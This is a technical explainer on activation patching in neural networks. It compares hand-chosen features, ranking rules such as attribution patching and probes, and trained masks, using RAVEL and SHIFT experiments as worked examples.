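# Learned masks and hand-chosen feature sets for causal interventions on neural networks

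## What it means to patch a set of features

Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, is an experimental method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher runs a network on one input but replaces some of its internal values with those it computed for a different input. If the output changes as a hypothesis predicts, the replaced values carried information that the network relies on. The method goes back to 2020 papers by Jesse Vig and co-authors and by Atticus Geiger and co-authors.

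In every patching experiment, researchers must choose which values to overwrite. A language model computes thousands of numbers for each word of its input, and a different choice can lead to a different conclusion about where the model stores a piece of information. Some researchers choose using what they already know about the candidates. Others score the candidates one at a time and keep the highest-scoring ones, or train a mask, a vector of soft on/off switches, by gradient descent (many small adjustments that each reduce an error). The patching itself is done and scored the same way whichever method they use.

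### Activations and feature bases

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A transformer language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a vector to each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. The stream at any point is therefore the sum of what earlier parts of the model added to it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses this property to trace features from layer to layer.

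Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, patched the residual stream because the outputs of all attention heads and feed-forward networks pass through it. They used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and residual-stream vectors of 4,096 numbers. They patched one vector at a time, at the last token of a name, where information the model has retrieved about the named thing probably collects. Llama2-7B splits "Paris" into more than one token, so they patched the last one, "is". Other experiments patch the output of individual attention heads instead.

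A vector of 4,096 numbers can be described in many coordinate systems. The simplest is the one the model uses to store the vector. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate information inside language models, calls each of these standard dimensions a neuron, whether or not a non-linear function comes before it. Neurons require no training and represent the vector exactly, but a single neuron usually helps represent several unrelated concepts, so researchers also try other coordinate systems, or feature bases.

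Principal component analysis rotates the axes so that the first follows the direction in which the activations vary most, the second follows the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. The rotation keeps the same number of coordinates and loses no information. The method doesn't use any information about concepts, so a component need not correspond to anything a person would name.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector in a larger number of coordinates, called latents, most of which are zero on any given input. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe, an encoder computes the latents z from the activation h, and a decoder computes an approximation ĥ from the latents:

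z = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D z + b_D

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, a column of W_D, and researchers hope each direction stands for one concept. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the 4,096-dimensional vectors of Llama2-7B.

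Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions specifically for one concept instead of selecting from existing features. The researcher supplies pairs of inputs and the output that patching should produce, and gradient descent finds k perpendicular directions so that patching them together produces that output. DAS is therefore the usual benchmark for what a patch at a given location can achieve when the basis can change.

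### The intervention step by step

The base input is the input on which the model runs, and the source input supplies the replacement values. The vectors h_base and h_source are the activations that the model computes at the same place on the two inputs. The function F translates a vector into the chosen feature basis, F⁻¹ translates it back, and S is the set of features to patch. The experiment has four steps.

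1. Run the model on the source input and encode: z_source = F(h_source).
2. Run the model on the base input up to the same place and encode: z_base = F(h_base).
3. Build a new code that takes the source value for each feature in S and the base value for all others. With a vector m that holds 1 for the features in S and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ for multiplication entry by entry, this is z_new = (1 − m) ∘ z_base + m ∘ z_source.
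4. Decode, h_new = F⁻¹(z_new), put h_new in the place of h_base, and let the model run on to its output.

With neurons, F does nothing. With principal components it is multiplication by a rotation matrix, and a DAS patch swaps the part of the vector that lies along the k learned directions. In all three bases the result has the same simple form:

h_new = h_base + Σ (z_source,i − z_base,i) d_i, summed over the features i in S,

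where d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i. The patch shifts the activation along the selected directions, by exactly the amount in which the two inputs differ, and leaves the rest alone.

Taking values from a real source input partly avoids a problem with setting features to zero or adding noise to them. Huang and colleagues point out that most conceivable interventions put a model into states that no input would ever produce, and that behaviour in such states is poor evidence about normal operation. Each patched coordinate has a value that occurs in practice, but the combination of coordinates from two different inputs may still be one that no single input would produce.

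### The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE fits this scheme imperfectly because its decoder does not invert its encoder. The decoded vector ĥ only approximates h, and the difference e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. If S is empty, the model should behave exactly as it does without any intervention. But encoding and decoding the activation replaces h_base with ĥ_base, which may change the output even though the experimenter has patched nothing. The measured effect of patching the selected latents therefore also includes the effect of the approximation.

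The remedy is to add the base input's error back after decoding:

h_new = Dec(z_new) + e_base = h_base + Dec(z_new) − Dec(z_base)

With this correction, a patch shifts activations only along the selected directions, as in the other bases, and the empty patch again leaves the model unchanged. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies the same correction in a vision model, adding only the change due to the chosen feature to the original image-patch vectors.

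The damage done by the approximation varies greatly. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that control simulated robots. In one of them, OpenVLA, the SAE at layer 16 accounted for 0.999 of the variance in the activations. When the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and changed nothing else, the robot's success rate fell from 68.0% to 0.0%. They attribute this to OpenVLA picking each movement from 256 discrete bins, so that a small error can select the wrong bin and mistakes accumulate over a task. The same test on a second robot model, π0.5, left success above 95% at every layer. When a language model predicts each next token of a fixed text, its outputs never become part of its input, so mistakes cannot accumulate in this way and the measured damage looks milder.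 In *ReSAE* (2026), substituting reconstructions at four layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B raised its prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.260 to 2.398 for the best SAEs at their best setting.

Papers differ on whether to add the SAE's error back when patching. Mueller and colleagues do so in all their SAE patches. Karvonen and colleagues do so in other tests but not in their version of the RAVEL test, because including the error often lowered the score by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plausible reason is that e_base contains whatever the SAE failed to capture about the base input, and leaving this unpatched pulls the output back towards the original answer. If so, omitting the error slightly improves the score, but the intervention no longer isolates the selected latents. This difference alone means that SAE scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

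### Paris, Tokyo and the RAVEL test

RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") is a dataset covering five types of entity. For cities, it lists six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone. It tests whether a set of features carries one of these attributes and none of the others. For Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept the 800 of 3,552 cities and 90 of 150 prompt templates on which the model answered most reliably (97.1% correct on average). This filtering is needed because a patch can only reveal how the model retrieves a fact if the model does retrieve it.

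One hypothesis might be that a set of features S encodes which country a city is in. To test it, the base input is a prompt about Paris, the source input is a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city", and the patch copies the values of the features in S from Tokyo to Paris. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan". It should still answer "French" when asked which language people in Paris speak, since language is a different attribute.

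The counterfactual label is the answer that the hypothesis predicts for a patched run. Mueller and colleagues derive it by writing the hypothesis as a small causal model, with one variable for each attribute, and making the same swap in that model. In RAVEL, the label always equals either the base city's value or the source city's, but in other tasks it can differ from both. One of their other tasks is two-digit addition, where the hypothesis includes a variable for the carried one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping only the carry gives the label 32, while the correct sums are 42 and 77.

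Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the model's output equals the counterfactual label. For RAVEL it helps to split this number in two. When the prompt asks for the targeted attribute, the label is the source's value, and the share of hits is the cause score. When the prompt asks for a different attribute, the label is the base's own value, and the share of hits, averaged over the other attributes, is the isolation score. Huang and colleagues take the mean of the two as their overall score:

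Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

Mueller and colleagues balance their version of the dataset so that half of the prompts ask for the targeted attribute, which makes IIA equal to the mean of cause and isolation. Without that balance, IIA would be easy to misread. For example, if only one prompt in ten called for a change, a patch that did nothing would reach an IIA of 90%.

A perfect score may be impossible for any method. If a patch changes Paris's country to Japan, the correct label for its continent is still Europe, even though Japan is in Asia, so a full score requires contradictory answers. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, based their whole test on changing the country while keeping the continent, or the reverse. In Llama2-7B, all five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had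 trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. The methods had different training objectives, which suggests that the model itself stores these facts together.

### What patching nothing and patching everything score

The scale of the average is harder to interpret than it looks. The table gives the outputs we would expect in the running example for two choices of S that require no knowledge of the model.

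| Prompt about Paris asks for | Counterfactual label | Output if S is empty | Output if S holds every feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country (the target) | Japan | France | Japan |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |

The empty patch changes neither the country nor anything else, so it scores 0 on cause and 100 on isolation, for an average of 50. The full patch makes the model treat Paris as Tokyo in every respect, so it scores 100 on cause and 0 on isolation, which also averages 50.

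A patch that transfers all attributes equally often has an average cause and isolation score of 50, whatever the rate of transfer. Suppose that base and source differ in every attribute and that each output is either the base's value or the source's. Let t be the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the output is the source's value, and let u be the same share for prompts about the other attributes. Then cause is t, isolation is 1 − u, and their average is ½ + ½ (t − u), which depends only on the gap between t and u. A patch that transfers everything 30% of the time therefore scores 50, and so does one that transfers everything 80% of the time.

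The baseline is higher on real datasets if base and source sometimes share the value of an attribute, as two European cities might. An unchanged answer then also counts as a successful change, and a swapped answer also counts as undisturbed. If this happens in a fraction a of cases, the empty and full patches both score ½ + a/2. Outputs that match neither value lower the score. Huang and colleagues measured 40.5 for the full patch on entities that the methods had not seen in training, and 39.5 on unseen prompts. A full patch is the same whatever the target, so t and u are equal on average and cannot explain the shortfall. Roughly a fifth of the outputs must have matched neither the base's value nor the source's. This is likely in part because the patch replaces only the last token of a name and leaves the earlier tokens in place.

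For the full patch on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, Mueller and colleagues report scores that average 45 to 53 across layers, depending on attribute and model, and 53 to 62 at the best layer. Picking the best of many layers tends to raise the score, and shared values may raise it further. Still, a method can score 62 on this benchmark without selecting any features.

An average of cause and isolation near 50 is no evidence of success, and it can reflect very different failures. Across all five types of entity, the best method in Huang and colleagues' comparison was a version of DAS trained for cause and isolation together. On verbs unseen in training, where the attributes include the past tense and the definition, it reached an isolation of 90.2 and a cause of 8.8. The average was 49.5, close to the result of not patching at all. A learned mask over neurons, trained for cause alone, reached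 a cause of 71.2 and an isolation of 15.7 on the same verbs, because its patch overwrote nearly everything about the verb. The DAS method did better on the country of a city, with a cause of 65.6, an isolation of 82.7 and an average of 74. An indiscriminate patch does not produce high scores on both measures.

Even with such a pair, some other set of the same size might have done as well. The usual control is a matched random set.

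### Why nobody can try every set

Given a basis and a score, testing every possible S and keeping the best is infeasible when there are many features. Each of m features is either in or out, so there are 2^m possible sets. For the 4,096 neurons of one residual-stream vector in Llama2-7B, that number has 1,234 digits.

Even a search restricted to small sets can still take years. Huang and colleagues needed 20 seconds on a single graphics card to evaluate 1,000 interventions. At that speed, testing each neuron alone on 1,000 examples takes about 23 hours. Testing all 8.4 million pairs would take more than five years, and testing all the triples more than seven thousand. The single-neuron tests can't replace these larger searches, because the effect of patching two features together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

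SAEs make the list of candidates longer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers one SAE for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a total of 425,984 latents. Sparsity rules out most of them for any particular pair of inputs, because patching a latent that has the same value on both changes nothing. In that study's examples, about 10,700 to 31,100 latents differed between the two inputs, which still leaves far too many possible sets to test them all.

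Researchers therefore have to narrow down the features before patching. They can choose features by hand, based on what each one responds to, or rank them by estimating each feature's effect separately. They can also train a mask, which adjusts the switches for all the features at once while the patched model runs, so the selection depends on the features' joint effect on the output.

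## Choosing features by hand or by ranking them

People who choose features by hand judge each candidate separately, and two people may disagree. A ranking rule scores every feature and keeps the top k, or all those above a threshold, so anyone who applies it to the same data gets the same set. Researchers often combine the two by using a rule to produce a shortlist and then reviewing it by hand.

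### Reading features and reusing circuits

A researcher usually judges an SAE latent by the passages of text on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. The website Neuronpedia displays both for many public SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) give examples from the small language model Pythia-70M. One latent is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née", so they read it as a gender feature. Another is active on "RN" and "nurse", which probably makes it a profession feature.

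Choosing features by hand only works if people can understand them. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features from Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random SAE latents 52.8. The 30 latents with the largest estimated effect on a profession classifier averaged 81.5, while 30 neurons chosen the same way averaged 36.0. Hand selection is therefore mostly limited to SAE latents.

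Choosing features by hand is also slow. At a minute each, reading all 425,984 latents in the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B would take about 7,100 hours, so a person needs a shortlist or an earlier analysis to start from.

The result of an earlier analysis is often a circuit, a set of model parts that together produce a behaviour. For example, Kevin Wang and co-authors identified the attention heads that GPT-2 uses for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Anyone who studies the same task can patch those heads without a new search. This has the advantage of fixing the set before the new experiment begins, but the set will lack any head that the original analysis missed.

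### Three ranking rules

The simplest rule is an activation contrast. The researcher sorts prompts into those that express a concept and those that don't, and scores each feature by the difference in its average activation:

contrast_i = mean of z_i with the concept − mean of z_i without it

Correlations and statistical tests on each feature are variants of the same idea.

A second rule scores each feature by the absolute value of its weight in a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that predicts the concept from the activations. Unlike a contrast, this weight depends on which other features the probe can use. If two latents always fire together, the probe may split the weight between them or give all of it to one.

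Neither rule involves any intervention on the model. Attribution patching does not intervene either, but it uses gradients to estimate what an intervention would do. Let m be a number that summarises the output, such as the log-probability of "Japan" minus that of "France". The true effect of patching feature i alone is the value of m after the patch minus its value before. The first-order estimate of that effect is

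score_i = (z_source,i − z_base,i) × ∂m/∂z_i,

with the derivative taken on the base input. If a latent rises from 1 on the base input to 4 on the source input, and m increases by 0.2 per unit of that latent, the estimated effect is 0.6.

For each pair of inputs, this takes two forward passes (one per input) and one backward pass to score all features at once. It would probably cut the 23 hours of single-neuron patching for one Llama2-7B vector to about a minute.

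The estimate assumes that m changes linearly between the two activations. Marks and colleagues compared it with real interventions on SAE latents and found it accurate in most of the model, but too low in the first feed-forward network and the early residual stream. In their own experiments, they replaced the single derivative with the average of ten, taken at evenly spaced points between the two activations. This method, called integrated gradients, was more accurate in the early layers. It takes more compute because the number of passes grows with the number of points and the depth of the network.

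Picking the k highest-scoring features treats a set's effect as the sum of its members' scores, so even perfectly accurate scores would not guarantee a good set. For example, if several features carry the same information, each may score low because the others make up for its removal.

### SHIFT: a ranked shortlist and a human decision

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) is the best-known procedure that combines a ranking with human judgement. Marks and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 paper with results for Pythia-70M, and added results for Gemma-2-2B in the version published in 2025. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, but the experiment still shows clearly what each step contributes.

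The aim is to stop a classifier from relying on a signal that its designers did not intend. Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses on a set where all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not show whether profession or gender was the intended signal. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

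SHIFT then has four steps.

1. Estimate each latent's effect on the classifier's accuracy and keep those above a threshold. With only one input at a time and no source to patch from, the estimate is for setting the latent to zero. This left 67 latents in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B.
2. Read each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 to be irrelevant.
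3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier's final layer on the original, unbalanced training set.

The table gives accuracies on the balanced set in percent. Profession accuracy should be high. Gender accuracy is the share of outputs that match the person's gender. It should be 50, the chance level. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

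| Classifier | Pythia-70M: profession | Gender | Worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No latents deleted | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents deleted | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT, steps 1 to 3 | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
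| Latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Deleting the chosen latents removed almost all of the classifiers' dependence on gender. In Gemma-2-2B it also damaged the classifier, but retraining repaired it without bringing the bias back. With retraining, both classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced labels, which SHIFT never uses. Deleting neurons worked much less well. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons, so they used the balanced labels to choose which ones to delete. Even then, profession accuracy reached only 75.5% in Pythia-70M and 65.1% in Gemma-2-2B.

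The two comparisons leave unclear how much of this is due to the human judgement in step 2. The random control mainly shows that the ranking in step 1 matters, because an arbitrary SAE latent probably has no effect on the classifier. The comparison with latents chosen using balanced labels is more relevant, since those also came from the shortlist and were equal in number. Marks and colleagues conclude from it that their reading was optimal or nearly so. But two selections of 55 from a list of 67 must share at least 43 latents, and two selections of 43 from 46 must share at least 40, so the two methods were bound to choose mostly the same latents. A better control would have been to delete the whole shortlist, or random subsets of it.

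*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task may also have been too easy. It trained a classifier directly on the word embeddings of a different model, before any layer had processed them, and left out gender-related tokens. Trained on the biased data, this classifier reached 92.7% on the unbiased set, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. Deleting words like "she" is therefore enough to solve this task, so success on it doesn't show that SHIFT could remove a more abstract signal. However, deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, while a person reading a shortlist might discover it.

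Marks and colleagues' baselines also support this. One of them used only the similarity between each biography and 20 hand-picked keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", with no SAE. In Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy was 90.2% for profession and 50.1% for gender, which was better than SHIFT without retraining and somewhat worse than SHIFT with retraining.

### Whether activation scores predict effects

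Contrasts and probes measure association, and a feature can be associated with an output without affecting it. Suppose two features always have equal values and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads only the first predicts the output perfectly, yet patching the first alone does not change the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and prove a more general result. Recorded activations only show how the output varies along the directions in which those activations varied. Two models could agree on every recorded example but respond differently to an edit in some other direction, and no score computed from the recordings could distinguish them. Gradients can distinguish them because they come from the model itself.

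They then measured how large the problem is in practice, using SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, including country capitals and simple arithmetic. They set single latents to zero and compared the change in the log-probability of the correct answer with predictions from the gradient and from a linear probe. When zeroing a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the linear probe did so in only 17 to 35%.

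The scoring partly explains why the success rate is below 50%, which looks worse than guessing. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a real estimated effect but a probe prediction of zero or nearly zero. Probes on activations averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

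The choice of score also changes which features a researcher would pick. In 28 comparisons across the four models, Guo and colleagues looked for the latent whose direction changed the output most when added to the activations. The gradient score ranked that latent first 16 times, FDFI (an association score that accounts for dependence between features) three times, and the probe coefficient once. They also deleted sets of up to ten latents on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in every combination of model and task, and larger average effects than those chosen by FDFI in three of the four models. They specified the analysis of sets after seeing their main results but before running it.

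Pushing activations to five times a latent's normal maximum made the gradient estimate wrong by more than half its size for most latents. The error should be smaller for patching, which stays within values that occur in practice. A set with a large effect may not have the intended effect, or may have other effects as well.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found a similar split with a different design. They built a single direction for each concept instead of selecting sets of features, and tested 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Directions built from average differences in activations were best at detecting the concept, while those built from gradients were best at changing the model's output. Within activation space, the gradient directions were about twice as effective as the activation directions,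 although most of that advantage disappeared when they used all layers together instead of choosing one.

For comparison, they also picked the SAE latent that best distinguished each concept and added its direction to the activations. This raised or lowered the probability of the target token by only 0.050 on average, the weakest result of all the methods. One reason is that a latent active on the word "she" indicates that "she" has just appeared, but an intervention has to act one step earlier to make the model write "she". Choosing latents by their activity before the target token increased the average change to 0.075, still far below the gradient methods, so timing explains only part of the gap.

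### When selected features do no better than random ones

A selection rule should at least beat random choice. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this for features that predict when a model will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, using eight datasets and two models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They trained probes to predict errors, confidence and uncertainty, kept up to 100 features with the largest weights from each probe, and combined the rankings.

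Many of the top features depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the right answer was labelled A or how the prompt was formatted. The researchers scored each feature for four such artifacts and removed any feature that scored high on at least one. This filter and some other requirements reduced 81,304 candidates to 2,205. The researchers ranked these and, from the top 300, kept the 55 whose directions aligned closely enough with the model's answer scores.

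They then set one feature at a time to zero, to its mean or to a higher value, and measured how much this changed the gap between the correct answer's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. When they intervened on the tokens of the question and the answer options, selected features changed the gap by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active features. At the last token of the prompt, random features had the larger effect, at 0.237 compared with 0.154 for selected features. In both cases the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

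The careful selection may have done worse than chance at the last token because of its filters. At that position the model is about to output a letter, and the filters removed features tied to particular letters or formats. A competing method without such filters produced much larger changes there (1.760), and 95.5% of its features failed the artifact test. However, it did not correct errors significantly more often, and its features were active far more often than the others.

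The selected features' advantage on the question and option tokens is also weaker than it looks. The random features did not exactly match the selected ones in how often they were active or how much the intervention changed the activations. Adjusting for the size of the intervention left a clear difference only for the answer options. Very few answers changed. In about 41,000 interventions on these tokens, selected features turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones.

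### When measured importance misleads

Researchers can also measure each feature's effect directly instead of estimating it. A common way is to set the feature to zero and record how much the model's predictions get worse. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that accidents of SAE training can dominate even this kind of ranking.

Language models produce a few extremely large activations, often on the first token of a text. In the middle layers of the models studied, these activations put 70 to 99.9% of all variance along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE could represent that direction with one latent, but it often uses dozens. Each points partly along the main direction and partly in other directions, and the parts in other directions cancel out. Deleting one latent breaks this cancellation and does a lot of damage, which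 makes the latent look important.

If those latents reflected something real about the model, a second SAE trained on the same data should contain them too. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as matched if the second SAE had one with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Four other models gave similar results. The problem did not occur in the two Gemma-2 models, where 87% and 92% of the top latents had a match, or in basic SAEs, which are trained with a penalty on the size of the latents.

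SHIFT probably escaped the problem for these reasons. Its SAEs for Pythia-70M were of the basic form, and its other model was Gemma-2-2B.

For existing SAEs, the remedy is to exclude from the ranking all latents that point noticeably along the first principal component. This removes 0.7 to 3.9% of the active latents, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 then have a match. Delisle and Tan tested the remedy with a patching experiment on subject–verb agreement, using five latents from each top 50. They counted a success only when patching these latents from a sentence whose subject differed in number flipped the model's preference between "is" and "are", and patching them from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not.

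| Model | Original ranking | After excluding the affected latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% |

The success rate in Gemma-2-2B was 64 to 65% with either ranking. The correction therefore helps where the problem exists, but results are still poor in two of the three affected models, so something else must be limiting them.

Attribution patching with a real source input should be less vulnerable than deletion. The massive activations are much the same for any text, so the latents that represent them should differ little between base and source and receive low scores. Delisle and Tan did not test this directly. When they replaced each latent's value with another of its non-zero values instead of zero, the share of top latents with a match rose to 83% in GPT-2 but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

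### For and against choosing by hand

A person reading the features might notice errors that a score misses. Choosing by hand also involves few free choices, and if the person makes them before seeing any test results, they can't be tuned to the test. In SHIFT, for example, the people reading the features saw no labels that separated gender from profession. A hand-chosen set can also be treated as a hypothesis, such as that these four latents represent the country a city is in, and a failed patch is evidence against that hypothesis. If a ranked set fails, the fault may lie with the score. Other researchers can also read a hand-chosen list and object to individual items.

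The main weakness is that people miss features. Marks and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the feature sets small enough to read. For one type of sentence in their subject–verb agreement work, this left 86 components in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. When they replaced everything outside these sets with average values, only 21% of the model's performance remained in both models. In Gemma-2-2B, latents that are active mainly on the marker at the start of a text can strongly affect the output, but the researchers left them out of SHIFT because nobody could interpret them.

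Labels can also mislead. Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often described a latent by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked its grammatical role ("plural nouns"). Someone who trusts such a label might leave the latent out of a study of grammar. Even an accurate description of when a latent is active is a poor predictor of what patching it will do, for the same reason that activation contrasts are.

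Trial and error is harder to detect. A researcher can patch a set, get a disappointing result, change the set and try again, and the paper may mention only the last attempt. Suppose ten different sets each have a true success rate of 50%, and the researcher tests each on its own 100 pairs of inputs. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average, by luck alone. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the set before the first patch, or by reporting how many sets they tried and testing the final one on new data.

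## Training a mask to choose the features

Unlike ranking, mask training patches all the candidate features at once, each by an adjustable amount, and uses gradient descent to change the amounts until the patched model gives the intended answer. The features whose amounts end up near 1 form the set. The usual version is differential binary masking (DBM), which both Huang et al. and Chaudhary and Geiger used on RAVEL.

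### The training procedure

Each feature i has one trainable number, m_i. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns it into a gate σ(m_i/T) between 0 and 1, where T is a positive number called the temperature. A closed gate (0) leaves the feature at its base value, and an open gate (1) gives it the source value. In between, the feature takes a mixture of the two:

z_new = (1 − σ(m/T)) ∘ z_base + σ(m/T) ∘ z_source

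This is the formula for an ordinary patch with gates in place of the fixed 0s and 1s. Training repeats five steps.

1. Take some pairs of base and source inputs with their counterfactual labels, such as a prompt about the country of Paris, a sentence about Tokyo and the label "Japan".
2. Mix the features using the current gates, decode, and let the model run on to its output.
3. Compute the loss. Its main part is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the patched model gives to the label. If "Japan" has a probability of 5%, this is 3.0, and at 90% it is 0.1. To this the researcher adds a sparsity penalty, a constant λ times some measure of the mask's size.
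4. Change every m_i slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's weights and the feature basis stay fixed.
5. Lower T a little and continue with new pairs.

After training, the researcher rounds every gate to 0 or 1 and scores the rounded mask on held-out pairs. Only this score is evidence about a set of features, because a mask with gates between 0 and 1 doesn't correspond to any set.

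Lowering the temperature T during training pushes the gates toward 0 or 1 before they are rounded. Huang and colleagues lowered T from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷. At the start, an m_i of 0.02 gives a gate of 0.88. Once T has fallen to 0.002, the same m_i gives 0.99995, and the gate's slope is several hundred times smaller, so the gate hardly responds to further training. If T falls too quickly, gates freeze before the gradient can correct them.

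Without the penalty, gates that neither help nor harm would stay roughly where they started. Huang and colleagues used λ Σ|m_i| and found that a λ of about 0.001 worked best. This pulls each m_i towards 0, which corresponds to a gate of 0.5, so it moves both open and closed gates towards half-open rather than strictly penalising patching. They select only features whose gate is very close to 1, which excludes half-open ones. But at the final temperature an m_i of 0.000001 gives a gate of 0.99995, so tiny differences could determine whether features near the boundary are selected. Penalising the gates themselves, with λ Σσ(m_i/T), would avoid this.

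The gradient in step 4 makes the relationship to ranking clear. By the chain rule,

∂loss/∂m_i = (slope of gate i) × (z_source,i − z_base,i) × ∂loss/∂z_i.

The product of the last two factors is the attribution patching score, with the loss as the output measure. Attribution patching computes the derivative once, with nothing patched, while mask training recomputes it at every step, with all the other features partly patched. In mask training, a feature's gradient therefore depends on which other gates are open. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a report on an online forum, gives this as the likely reason why masks can find better sets than rankings.

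Training a mask is fairly quick. Training on 10,000 pairs would take about ten minutes at the speed Huang and colleagues measured for plain patching, assuming a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass. The total time grows when researchers repeat the training for every layer, attribute and penalty.

### Other kinds of gate

A DBM gate is never exactly 0 or 1 during training, so the loss can fall because of mixtures that disappear when the gate is rounded. Other gates reduce this problem. Most of them come from research on pruning, which removes weights from a network to make it smaller.

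Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, introduced the hard concrete gate, which adds noise and then clips the result. For each gate, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + a)/β)

gate = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)),

where a is the trainable number and β a temperature. (The constants 1.2 and −0.1 are the usual choice.) Any s below 1/12 gives a gate of exactly 0, and any s above 11/12 gives exactly 1. With a = 0 and β = 0.5, this happens in roughly half of the draws. The noise also makes it hard for training to rely on one particular mixture, because the mixture changes at every step.

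A natural penalty for hard concrete gates is the expected number of open gates. Each gate has probability σ(a + 2.4β) of not being 0, and the penalty is the sum of these probabilities. This sum varies smoothly with a, whereas the actual number of open gates jumps and has no useful gradient. After training, the researcher removes the noise and sets each gate to 1.2σ(a) − 0.1, clipped to between 0 and 1. The gate's value can still be a fraction, so a threshold is needed to obtain a set. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies a threshold in this way.

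Straight-through estimation rounds the gates to exactly 0 or 1 when the model runs during training, but computes gradients as if they had not been rounded. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, combined this with random noise. They wanted to find out only which weights a network uses, and they insisted on binary masks because a fractional mask can rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, used a fixed threshold without noise. Louizos and colleagues point out that ignoring the rounding biases the gradient.

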